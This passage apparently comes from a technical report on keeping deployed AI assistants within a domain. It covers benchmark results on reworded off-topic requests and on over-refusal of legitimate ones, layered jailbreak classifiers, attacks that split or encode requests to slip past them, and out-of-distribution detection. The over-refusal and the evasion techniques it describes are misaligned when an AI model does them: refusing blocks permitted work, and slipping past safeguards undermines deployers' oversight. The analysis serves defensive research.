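*OffTopicEval*, first published in September 2025 and later revised, mainly tests rewording. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including ones for a bank and a human-resources department. Each prompt describes the assistant's role, lists permitted and forbidden requests, and includes rules for resisting manipulation. There is no separate gate, so the model itself has to refuse forbidden requests.

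Every assistant received the same 3,351 plain off-topic questions. A Llama model then reworded each question to suit each assistant, producing about 70,000 English versions. The researchers also asked each assistant 50 in-domain questions, which ChatGPT-5 wrote and three people checked.

The overall score combines acceptance and refusal. If a is the share of in-domain questions that the assistant accepts, and r is the average of its refusal rates on plain and reworded questions, the score is

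S = 2ar / (a + r).

The table shows results in English for some of the models, as percentages.

| Model | In-domain accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Reworded off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 78 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97 |
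| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60 |

Qwen-3 refused nearly every plain off-topic question but answered most of the reworded ones. Its score of 78 is weaker than it looks, since an assistant that accepted every in-domain question, refused every plain off-topic one and answered every reworded one would still score 67. Mistral has the best score among the open models, but it refused more than a quarter of the in-domain questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused reworded questions far more often than plain ones, so a deployer can't tell from a test with plain questions how a model will handle reworded ones.

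The plain questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Few bank customers would send a multiple-choice question about anatomy, so these questions are probably easier to recognise as out of scope than the requests a card-support assistant would have to decline in practice, such as a question about a loan.

Rewriting also changed the questions more than the researchers intended. Five models got 67% to 71% of the questions reworded for the banking assistant right, compared with 81% to 85% of the originals. Each model gave the same answer to both versions only about three-quarters of the time. Some of the rewritten questions may have been different questions or just harder ones, although another model that the researchers used to compare the versions judged the content to be the same in 98.6% of cases. Either way, a user who disguises a question like this is less likely to get a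 correct answer.

The test may understate what a persistent person can do, because the Llama model wrote its versions without adjusting them to the assistants' replies. The researchers used a further disguise, which they did not disclose, to get both ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside the assistant's domain. They consider a high score necessary but not sufficient for a safe assistant.

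The researchers also concluded that models that reason before answering are easier to fool, but their results for reworded questions are mixed. Reasoning cut the refusal rate of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model from 46% to 6% but raised that of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model from 24% to 93%.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model had a 99.99% success rate on the company's own tests of whether it keeps to a developer's instructions when users try to override them. That is encouraging for system prompts, but rewording is a different problem, because a reworded question is written to look as if the instructions allow it instead of asking the model to ignore them.

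### After the first wrong answer

Wrongly answering one question can make a model more likely to wrongly answer the next. *OffTopicEval* tested this on a smaller scale, using only the human-resources assistant. Each conversation began with a reworded question that the model had previously answered, followed by another reworded question. Llama-3.3's refusal rate on reworded questions fell from 69% to 3%, and Mistral's from 93% to 29%. Qwen-3 30B held up best of the five models, with its rate falling from 95% to 70%.

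Some models also refused plain questions less often after an earlier attempt had succeeded. Llama-3.3 refused nearly all of them at the start of a conversation, but only 53% after one success. The refusal rates of Mistral and Gemma-3 hardly changed.

One likely reason is that the model's off-topic answer is now part of its context and serves as a precedent. If so, a deployer that notices a stray answer should remove it from the history or start a new conversation. A separate gate that reads only the latest message wouldn't be affected, but it would have difficulty classifying legitimate short replies such as "the blue one".

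### Restating the request first

The same researchers tried two defences, each adding a short instruction after the user's message. One reminds the model to return to its system prompt. The other tells it to restate the request in its simplest form before responding, which should remove the disguise. The table gives the results in English, again as percentages.

| Model | Accepted in-domain: no addition | Reminder | Restatement | Refused reworded: no addition | Reminder | Restatement |
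|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 91.4 | 4.2 | 85.4 | 37.1 |
| Phi-4 | 95.1 | 84.4 | 90.8 | 27.8 | 80.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 | 37.1 | 92.7 | 18.2 | 69.3 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 56.6 | 81.9 | 37.3 | 93.8 | 70.6 |

The reminder worked very well for Llama-3.3 and hardly affected legitimate users, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused over 40% of in-domain questions when given the same reminder. The effect also depended on language. In Hindi, the reminder cut Mistral's acceptance of in-domain questions from 67% to 19%. A bank that serves customers in English and Spanish would have to test such an instruction in both languages.

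The reminder adds no information about the question, so Llama-3.3 must already have been able to recognise many of the off-topic questions it had been answering. Its failures seem to come more from giving too little weight to the system prompt than from being unable to recognise disguised questions.

Rewording can also cause a model to refuse harmless requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested models on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and on paraphrases of those prompts. Of about 10,700 prompts in all, OpenAI's o3 refused 8%, GPT-4o mini 4% and the much older Llama 2 13B 62%. A model might accept one wording of a request and refuse another, for example by helping a customer who asks how to cancel a stolen card but not one who asks how to "kill" it. The check that paraphrases kept their original meaning was fairly loose,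 so some probably asked for something slightly different. Still, a deployer should test several wordings of each legitimate request as well as of each forbidden one.

### Anthropic's gate for weapons questions

Laboratories have run much larger tests on gates that block a few dangerous subjects. These are denylist gates, because the models will discuss almost anything else. People also have a stronger motive to get past them than to make a bank's chatbot write a poem.

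Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a gate for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its developers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is allowed and what isn't. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A model uses the list to generate example requests and answers, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The developers then train one classifier to check inputs and another to check outputs.

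On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computation by 23.7%. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by 183 people, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computation to run.

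In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions from a model guarded by classifiers. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants had by the end. One of them used a method that Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, meaning that it worked across the questions. Real attackers would have had a harder time, because participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week, as it could in normal use.

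### Judging the answer with the conversation

Further tests exposed a weakness in checking inputs and outputs separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered the pieces of a request through a long, harmless text, so that the input classifier missed it. Others had the model disguise its answer, which the output classifier could not decode because it checked the answer without the request.

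The researchers replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It runs while the model is writing and can stop the answer partway. This helps with split requests because the model often puts the pieces together in its answer, where they are easier to recognise.

Reading everything with a larger classifier is expensive, so later versions work in stages. The final one has three steps:

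1. A probe on the protected model's internal representations scores every exchange.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a larger separate classifier reads the exchange too. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic.
3. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

The probe needs little extra computation because it uses what the model has already computed while processing the text. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations for each token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe also tends to make different mistakes from the separate classifiers. Their scores agreed less closely with the probe's than with each other's, which partly answers Bloomfield and Rushby's worry that two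 guards may fail on the same cases.

The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious break if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, where "detailed" means at least half as complete as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Compute, with the older system at 100 | Share of real traffic refused | Serious breaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
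| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final version saves a lot of computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts its overhead at about 1% of the model's own computation. The company also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but that is relative to the original system. Compared with the older design in the table, the drop is about a third.

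The evidence that the final version is more robust is weaker than the rates suggest, because there were so few breaks. If it had been no better than the old version, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious breaks on average, with more than a one-in-ten chance of producing one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

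Paid participants found no method that got such detailed answers to all eight questions from either the two-stage version or the final version. Experts working outside the reward programme did find one for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Disguising a request can get it past a gate but also make the model's answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two successful disguises to a hard set of science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The loss varied considerably between methods, so someone may find a disguise that reduces accuracy much less.

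### Why these gates refuse so little

For a bank, wrongly refusing only 0.05% of in-domain messages, or about 48 out of 95,000 a day, would be excellent. The gate tested on JPMorgan's cash-management chatbot appears to have refused about 16% of the queries it should have admitted.

The difference probably has more to do with where the boundary lies than with the quality of the classifiers. Few ordinary conversations come close to the subject of nerve agents, but a card desk routinely gets questions on both sides of its boundary, some about cards and others about loans or lawsuits. Anthropic's gate also has more room for error because it has to stop detailed help with weapons but can let most chemistry through.

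Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. People who work near the forbidden subject, such as chemists, may therefore be refused far more often than the average of one request in 2,000.

The bank could still check requests in stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a fast subject classifier to pick out conversations about biology, then a classifier that uses more compute to examine those more closely. A subject gate used this way doesn't refuse anyone, so it can be wrong quite often and still be useful.

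### OpenAI's limits on cyber requests

Requests about cybersecurity are harder to restrict than requests about chemical weapons because defenders and attackers ask for much the same things. Someone who wants to fix a flaw in a program often has to show first that an attacker could exploit it.

OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the cyber capability level it calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests, added classifiers, and initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

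OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that protect the released product, so the product should be harder to jailbreak than these rates imply. The comparison with the older model may make Astra look better than it should, because OpenAI generates the prompts in its fixed tests by attacking earlier models. OpenAI guards against another distortion by taking half of those prompts from an attacking program that it didn't use in training.

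Persistence helps the attacker, as it did with the Chevrolet assistant. If each disguised request had an independent 8.5% chance of success against the unprotected model, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also tests Astra against programs that adjust their approach over several messages. The model passes a test of n attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this test.

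OpenAI expects "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. It warns that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, but doesn't say how often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessor, but this is a claim about requests in general and may not hold for security engineers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a commercial reason to reduce the friction.

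OpenAI also has the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. A denylist defined only by subject would have to treat a hospital's security team and a suspected criminal alike. Judging the account lets OpenAI be stricter with the suspected criminal, although it can misjudge accounts too.

### Would a gate as capable as the model be enough?

A gate that can interpret every message the model can should catch most encoded requests. Anthropic's probe comes close to this because it uses the model's internal activations. In a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, it did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one. The theorem about weak filters doesn't apply to the probe, because the theorem assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals.

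Most banks rent their models and can't inspect the internal representations. Using a second run of the same model as the gate would also remove the difference in reading ability between the gate and the model, but the same trick might work on both runs.

Strong reading ability doesn't stop a model from answering reworded questions that it should refuse. In *OffTopicEval*, where each model acted as its own gate, GPT-5 answered more than a third of the reworded questions, and still answered a quarter when it had to restate each question first. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, so developers can evidently train models to resist rewording. But GPT-5.2's poor result in the JPMorgan test suggests that even a capable model needs information about which requests the deployer allows.

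Some reworded requests, like the schoolboy's, do so little harm that the bank may not need to stop them. A weapons question is equally harmful however it is worded, so the gate should allow or block it based on what the answer would let someone do.

A more capable gate doesn't help with split requests either, unless it receives all the pieces. Within one conversation, the gate can check the whole history, though this takes more computation for each new message. Across conversations, the deployer has to keep records and connect them. OpenAI says it has improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations and expanded what its monitoring systems can consider for high-risk users. Its tests also include conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on these tests, which it also runs with a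 safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations.

A bank can connect conversations more easily than most deployers because its customers log in. It can notice that one account has asked for forty small parts of a larger request in a week, though it would have to keep and analyse more of what customers write. If a person spreads the request over several companies' assistants, each company receives only some of the parts.

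## Whether unfamiliar text can be detected

The gates described so far require someone to specify what to allow or block, in a system prompt, a list of intents or a set of labelled examples. A statistical test might remove that work. The bank would collect a large sample of ordinary customer messages, and software would flag any new message unlike them.

Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. As Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) define it in *AP-OOD*, an input x is out-of-distribution if

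p(x) < ε,

where p is the probability distribution that produced the reference data and ε is a threshold that someone chooses. Nobody knows p for text. A detector therefore computes a score that should be high for texts like the reference data and low for others, and accepts a text if its score is high enough.

Researchers usually set the cut-off so that the detector accepts 95% of reference texts that it hasn't processed before. A bank that did the same with 95,000 in-domain messages a day would reject 4,750 of them.

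### A new subject or a new style

A text can differ from the reference sample in subject, style or both. "Can I get a mortgage with you?" has a new subject, even if the customer types it as casually as any card question. A solicitor's formal letter about a card dispute has a new style. The bank wants to stop the first message and answer the second, so a detector that reacts to both kinds of change will wrongly stop the letter.

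*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared two kinds of detection methods on 14 pairs of English datasets. Methods that estimate how probable a text is did better when the style changed, while those that use a classifier's confidence did better when the subject changed. Both generally failed on challenge data, which is written to expose a model's weaknesses.

### Confidence, energy and distance

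Suppose the bank has a classifier that sorts messages into card intents. For each intent k, it computes a number f_k, and a larger number means a better match. The maximum softmax probability converts these numbers into probabilities and takes the largest:

max over k of exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_c), summed over every intent c.

The energy score uses the same numbers but keeps their overall size:

T × log Σ exp(f_c / T), where T is a constant, often 1.

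In an invented example with three intents, a question about a lost card produces the values 6, 2 and 1, and a question about football produces 1, −3 and −4. The maximum softmax probability is 0.976 for both, because it depends only on the differences between the values. The energy score is 6.02 for the lost card and 1.02 for football, so it distinguishes the two questions.

A general-purpose model that writes text has no list of intents to choose from. A detector can instead use embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. If z is the embedding of a new message, μ the average embedding of the reference messages and Σ their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

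d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The covariance matrix makes the distance depend on how much the reference messages vary in each direction. A difference of 3 adds 9 to d² in a direction where their standard deviation is 1, but only 0.09 where it is 10. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) found that this distance separated 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones much better than straight-line distance did.

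Developers often average the embeddings of a message's tokens to get one embedding for the whole message, but averaging can hide what is unusual about it. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens. In familiar texts, one token's embedding lies near (1, 1) and the other's near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The average is about (0, 0) in both cases, so no distance between averages can separate the two kinds of text. Their method learns which tokens to weight more heavily.

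### Perplexity and typing errors

Another approach is to ask how well a language model predicts the message. Perplexity measures this. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, each given the tokens before it, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A perplexity of 8 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens at each step. A detector of this kind flags texts with high perplexity.

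Consider two messages to the card assistant, with invented probabilities and each word treated as one token.

| "Please write a poem about autumn" | Probability | "my crad is blokced pls hlep" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please | 1/32 | my | 1/16 |
| write | 1/8 | crad | 1/4,096 |
| a | 1/2 | is | 1/4 |
| poem | 1/16 | blokced | 1/1,024 |
| about | 1/2 | pls | 1/64 |
| autumn | 1/16 | hlep | 1/256 |

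The probabilities for the poem request multiply to 2^−18, so its perplexity is 2^(18/6) = 8. Those for the blocked-card message multiply to 2^−42, so its perplexity is 2^(42/6) = 128. With a cut-off of 50, the detector would accept the poem request and reject the message from the customer who needs help. Perplexity under a general model mostly measures how fluent and ordinary a text is, and people can write fluently about any topic.

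### Comparing two models

The bank can correct for fluency by comparing two models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, start with a general model and a copy of it fine-tuned on the reference texts. Their score is

S(x) = p_general(x) / p_fine-tuned(x),

and a high value means that the text is unfamiliar. The general model stands in for everything people might write. If the two models find a text equally hard to predict because it is badly spelled, the difficulty cancels out.

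Suppose the bank fine-tunes a copy on its customers' messages, including their typing errors. The copy might give the poem request a probability of 2^−27 and the message about the blocked card 2^−31. The ratio is then 2^9 = 512 for the poem request and 2^−11, or about 0.0005, for the card message, so the detector can stop the poem request and let the customer's message through. The certificate that Emde and colleagues developed for answers relies on a similar ratio.

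The comparison also reduces the effect of length. Every extra token lowers a text's total probability, so short texts tend to look familiar whatever they are about. Zhang and colleagues tested this with long newsgroup posts as the familiar texts and short sentences from film reviews as the unfamiliar ones. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random familiar text and a random unfamiliar one correctly, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The plain probability from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.008, so it ranked almost every pair wrongly. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. Perplexity would also avoid most of the length problem, because it averages over tokens.

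The ratio can still fail when the unfamiliar texts aren't ordinary language. On a collection of text messages, it detected spam less well than the plain probability did (0.866 against 0.960). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to spammers' deliberate misspellings, to which the general model also assigns low probability.

### Unlike what?

All these scores compare a message with some reference data. For an older, narrow model, the obvious reference was its training data. A general-purpose model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses text about almost every subject. Its developers rarely publish that text. European law requires a summary of it, but nobody can compute a message's distance from a summary.

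Full access wouldn't help the bank much either. The pretraining text contains poems, recipes and tenancy agreements, so requests about them would look familiar. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that even extremely large models are limited by their training data and can be confidently wrong about rare cases. That is a good reason to want a detector, but "unlike the training data" is still not a criterion the bank can check.

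The reference text must therefore come from the application. If the bank has fine-tuned its model, it can use the fine-tuning set. Otherwise it can use its own traffic, but a new assistant has none, and real traffic includes off-topic messages. If 2% of 100,000 logged messages are off-topic, the detector will learn those 2,000 messages as normal unless somebody removes them. To do that, staff need a rule about what belongs, which is the written boundary the test was supposed to replace.

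The bank could also use the messages on which it tested the assistant and found the answers good. This ties the detector most closely to evidence, because a low score then means that the bank hasn't tested anything similar. But the detector has to measure similarity in the respect that matters, and the coin-flip task that Mock and colleagues use as an example shows how it can fail. In that task, only texts with at most two flips are in-domain. Take these three texts:

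- "A coin is heads up. Ana flips it. Ben flips it."
- "A coin is heads up. Ana flips it. Ben flips it. Carla flips it."
- "A penny lies tails up on the bar, and the landlord turns it over."

The second text is outside the tested range, although it only adds one short sentence of the same kind to the first. The third is inside the range because it has one flip, but its wording is quite different. Embeddings will probably place the first two texts close together and the third further away. Perplexity won't help either, since "Carla flips it" is easy to predict after two similar sentences. A program that counts flips would classify all three correctly, but whoever writes it has to know that the number of flips matters.

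### How well the scores work

Hofmann and colleagues tested several scores for detecting unfamiliar text on PEGASUS, a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. They set a threshold for each score that accepted 95% of BBC articles, then measured how many texts from other sources it also accepted.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Articles from many newspapers | Reddit posts | Chat conversations |
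|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the model's summary | 78% | 79% | 48% | 47% |
| Mahalanobis distance of the input | 92% | 64% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Their own method, on the input | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Mahalanobis distance identified nearly all the Reddit posts and chats as unfamiliar, which differ from BBC articles in style as well as subject. But it accepted nearly all the CNN and Daily Mail articles as familiar. A newer method did far better on these articles, but on English–French translation it still accepted 70% of unfamiliar texts, compared with 77% for the best earlier method. The models tested, PEGASUS and a translation system, are much narrower than current general-purpose models.

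Zhang and colleagues used larger models on the CLINC150 chatbot queries, where the out-of-scope queries resemble the supported ones. The ratio from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.917. It misclassified 38% of one group at a cut-off that classified 95% of the other correctly. An older method that also used the intent labels had an AUROC of 0.982 and misclassified 9%. The labels help a great deal, but they are part of a written boundary, because somebody had to choose the 150 intents.

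*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) tested the LLaMA models and found that the cosine distance between embeddings worked well with a single example of each class, which would suit a bank with little data. A deployer can also have a language model generate unfamiliar texts, as Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) did in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. This greatly reduced false positives on nine pairs of datasets, in some cases to zero. A detector built this way is much like a trained topic classifier.

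Ganguly and colleagues apply the idea to safety. They use about 40,000 harmless requests as the reference and flag anything far from them in three embedding models. They require the detector to catch 95% of harmful texts, whereas Hofmann and colleagues fix the opposite error rate. In tests with two collections of offensive posts, the detector wrongly flagged 2.0% and 3.5% of harmless requests, while the best competing method flagged 75.2% and 61.7%.

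These two results probably overstate how well the detector works. The harmful texts were tweets and the harmless ones were instructions to an assistant, so it could do well just by recognising tweets. But Ganguly and colleagues also report leading results on jailbreak benchmarks, where the harmful texts are requests, so recognising tweets can't fully explain its performance. They argue that hostile prompts have to deviate from normal language to work. Their argument fits strings of odd characters better than requests reworded to look ordinary, as in *OffTopicEval*.

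Their reference set is also too broad for a domain gate. It consists of general requests to assistants, so a request for a lasagne recipe would look typical. The bank would have to replace those requests with questions about cards and retest the detector on questions about loans.

### What the theory allows

Experiments can only test detectors on the unfamiliar texts that researchers chose. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a detector that trains only on familiar data can deal with whatever else turns up. They call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error as its sample grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. Their main results are:

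- If every combination is possible, detection isn't learnable, except in trivial cases.
- If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, detection isn't learnable when the available rules include one that makes no errors on the familiar data and one that makes none on the unfamiliar data.
- Even without overlap, detection isn't learnable if the detector chooses from a family of rules of limited complexity, some rule in the family can flag any given input, and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule may accept.
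- If there are only finitely many candidates for the familiar distribution, and the inputs lie in a bounded space, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each candidate, one rule must come close to the lowest error on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it.

A bank can expect customers with different problems to send the same message. "It still isn't working" could come from someone with a new card or someone filling in a mortgage application, and a detector that reads only those words can't distinguish the two.

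For detectors based on standard neural networks, Fang and colleagues also show that, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length meets that condition. But if an unfamiliar message can differ from a familiar one by a single letter, the only safe rule is to admit nothing outside the sample. Because there are 10^500,000 possible contexts, customers will keep writing new messages, which that rule would reject.

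Detection is much easier if there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that it is possible when all unfamiliar inputs lie more than a fixed distance τ from the familiar ones. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a known example. If the familiar inputs also occupy a region of limited size, the bank could calculate in advance how many examples it needs. Without a gap, detection can still work if the probabilities change smoothly between nearby inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

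The theory fits the experimental results. Chat conversations are very different from BBC articles, so detectors easily tell them apart. Questions about interest on a card and interest on a loan may differ by one word, and Fang and colleagues say that such near cases may not be learnable. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they prove similar impossibility results for AUROC. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so the bank couldn't solve the problem by choosing a better cut-off. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

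### Deriving an operating domain from data

Some engineers want to use data to draw the boundary itself. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center, in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive an operational design domain (ODD) from recorded operating conditions. Each recorded condition x_i that belongs in the ODD becomes an anchor. A new condition x has an affinity to that anchor of

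α_i(x) = exp(−½ (x − x_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − x_i)),

which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σ_i sets how quickly it falls. The method combines the affinities as

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

and places x inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold.

In an invented example, an aircraft system has worked at 1,000 and 2,000 feet, and each anchor has a width of 500 feet. At 1,500 feet, the affinity to each anchor is 0.61 and the combined value is 0.85. At 3,000 feet, the combined value is 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, 1,500 feet is inside the ODD and 3,000 feet is outside it.

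The engineers choose what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude, and software sets the threshold using data kept aside. If a condition known to be outside gets too high a value, the software shrinks the anchors responsible until the value is low enough. This method can capture dependencies that a table of separate limits misses, such as a landing speed that is acceptable only in good weather.

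The method would suit some of the numerical limits in the card-support statement. The bank could record message length, number of turns and the amount in dispute for conversations that went well, then work out which combinations it has evidence for. To apply the method to subject and task, the bank would have to replace those measurements with text embeddings, which would work only if several conditions held.

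The embeddings would have to represent the conditions that affect the assistant's performance. An engineer chooses altitude as a variable because it affects the aircraft, but nobody chose what each number in an embedding represents. The distances between embeddings would also have to reflect differences in how the assistant must respond, but "Block my card" and "Don't block my card" may be close together.

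The method also assumes that the measurements vary independently near each anchor. Christensen and colleagues note that if this is false, collecting more data won't necessarily remove the error. They exclude neural detectors because a learned detector would need an ODD of its own. An embedding model is also learned, so the bank would have to show where that model works before using it to define where the assistant works.

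Even if all this were true, the result would be a region in a space of perhaps 1,024 dimensions. Software could check whether a message was inside it, but staff couldn't read the boundary and agree on what it excludes. The bank would still need a written statement for its customers, auditors and regulators.

### Unfamiliar messages and wrong answers

A detector can give fairly good evidence that a message is unlike the reference data, but the assistant may still answer that message well. Unfamiliar text is most closely linked to bad answers in narrow models. Hofmann and colleagues mention that summarisers trained on BBC articles often respond to a CNN article with "All images are copyrighted". Zhang and colleagues asked MetaMath, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, whether there are nuclear power plants in the US. It calculated that 30 of the 50 states is 60%, multiplied back, and answered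 30.

The question about power plants was too short for the ratio for the question alone to be useful. On a set of similar yes-or-no questions, that ratio had an AUROC of 0.13. When Zhang and colleagues had the model answer first and computed the ratio for the answer given the question, the AUROC rose to 0.75. For a legal chatbot on the same questions, the ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of only 0.13, while the ratio for the answer alone had 0.89. A deployer would therefore have to test which version works for its model.

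A general-purpose model can often handle unfamiliar messages. It would probably understand the solicitor's letter, and current models should have little trouble with a third coin flip. A model can also fail on even the most familiar messages when the right answer depends on something outside the message, such as a pending dispute or a new fee. No score based on the message alone can detect those failures.

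The same mathematics may be more useful when applied to the model's answer. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat each choice of the next token as a classification and adapt these scores to it. They report strong accuracy in detecting made-up content in reasoning tasks, using a single answer and no extra training. Their detector checks for signs of error while the model is answering, so it doesn't need to determine whether the request was in-domain.

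The bank can measure whether unfamiliarity predicts errors in its own application. It could score 1,000 test messages for familiarity and compare the assistant's error rates on the more familiar half and the less familiar half. If the assistant gets 5% of the more familiar half wrong and 15% of the rest, it may be worth sending the least familiar messages to staff. If the rates are 5% and 6%, turning unfamiliar messages away would mostly inconvenience customers. The bank could still use the score to keep its tests up to date. For example, if a cluster of unfamiliar messages appeared after the launch of a new card, staff could use them as new test cases.

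## Whether in-context learning makes the domain impossible to fix

Gates and detectors are designed for an assistant with a settled job, where the bank only has to decide which messages fall within that job. But a customer can define a new job and ask the assistant to do it in the same message. On one view, this makes an operating domain impossible to fix, however good the gate is.

### The argument

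An operating domain is a set of inputs for a fixed function. Suppose a program calculates the fee for a cash withdrawal from its amount. Its makers can declare that it accepts amounts up to €500, test it across that range, and block larger amounts. This works because the program will treat each amount the same way next year as it did during the test.

A language model M reads a single sequence of text, and one part of that text determines what it does with the rest. If p is the part that sets the task and x is the remainder,

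M(p · x) = f_p(x),

where the dot joins the two texts and f_p is the function the model computes once it has read p. Which inputs are sensible for f_p depends on p, and users write some of p themselves. So the set of sensible inputs changes with the input, and testers can't cover functions that users will only define after release.

Suppose a customer types "spoon: mip, kettle: mip, bicycle: dov, wheelbarrow:" to the bank's assistant. The three examples turn "wheelbarrow", which would be meaningless on its own, into a question. The answer is probably "dov", because mips seem to be kitchen things and dovs things with wheels. If the examples had been "spoon: 5, kettle: 6, bicycle: 7", the answer would have been 11, the number of letters in "wheelbarrow".

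The bank couldn't have tested the mip task before the customer invented it. A tester might not know how to mark the answer either, because the examples fit more than one rule. "Spoon" and "kettle" both contain a double letter and "bicycle" doesn't, so if the rule is having a double letter, a wheelbarrow is a mip. Three examples still leave 2^997 of the 2^1,000 (about 10^301) ways to sort 1,000 nouns under two labels.

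### From a few examples to any program

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) drew wide attention to in-context learning. It introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 received each task entirely as text, with a few examples, and its weights did not change. It did well on many tasks but struggled on some datasets.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) studied in-context learning in a controlled setting in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on number problems. Given examples of a linear function absent from its training, a transformer predicted further values about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method. Other transformers learned decision trees and small neural networks from examples.

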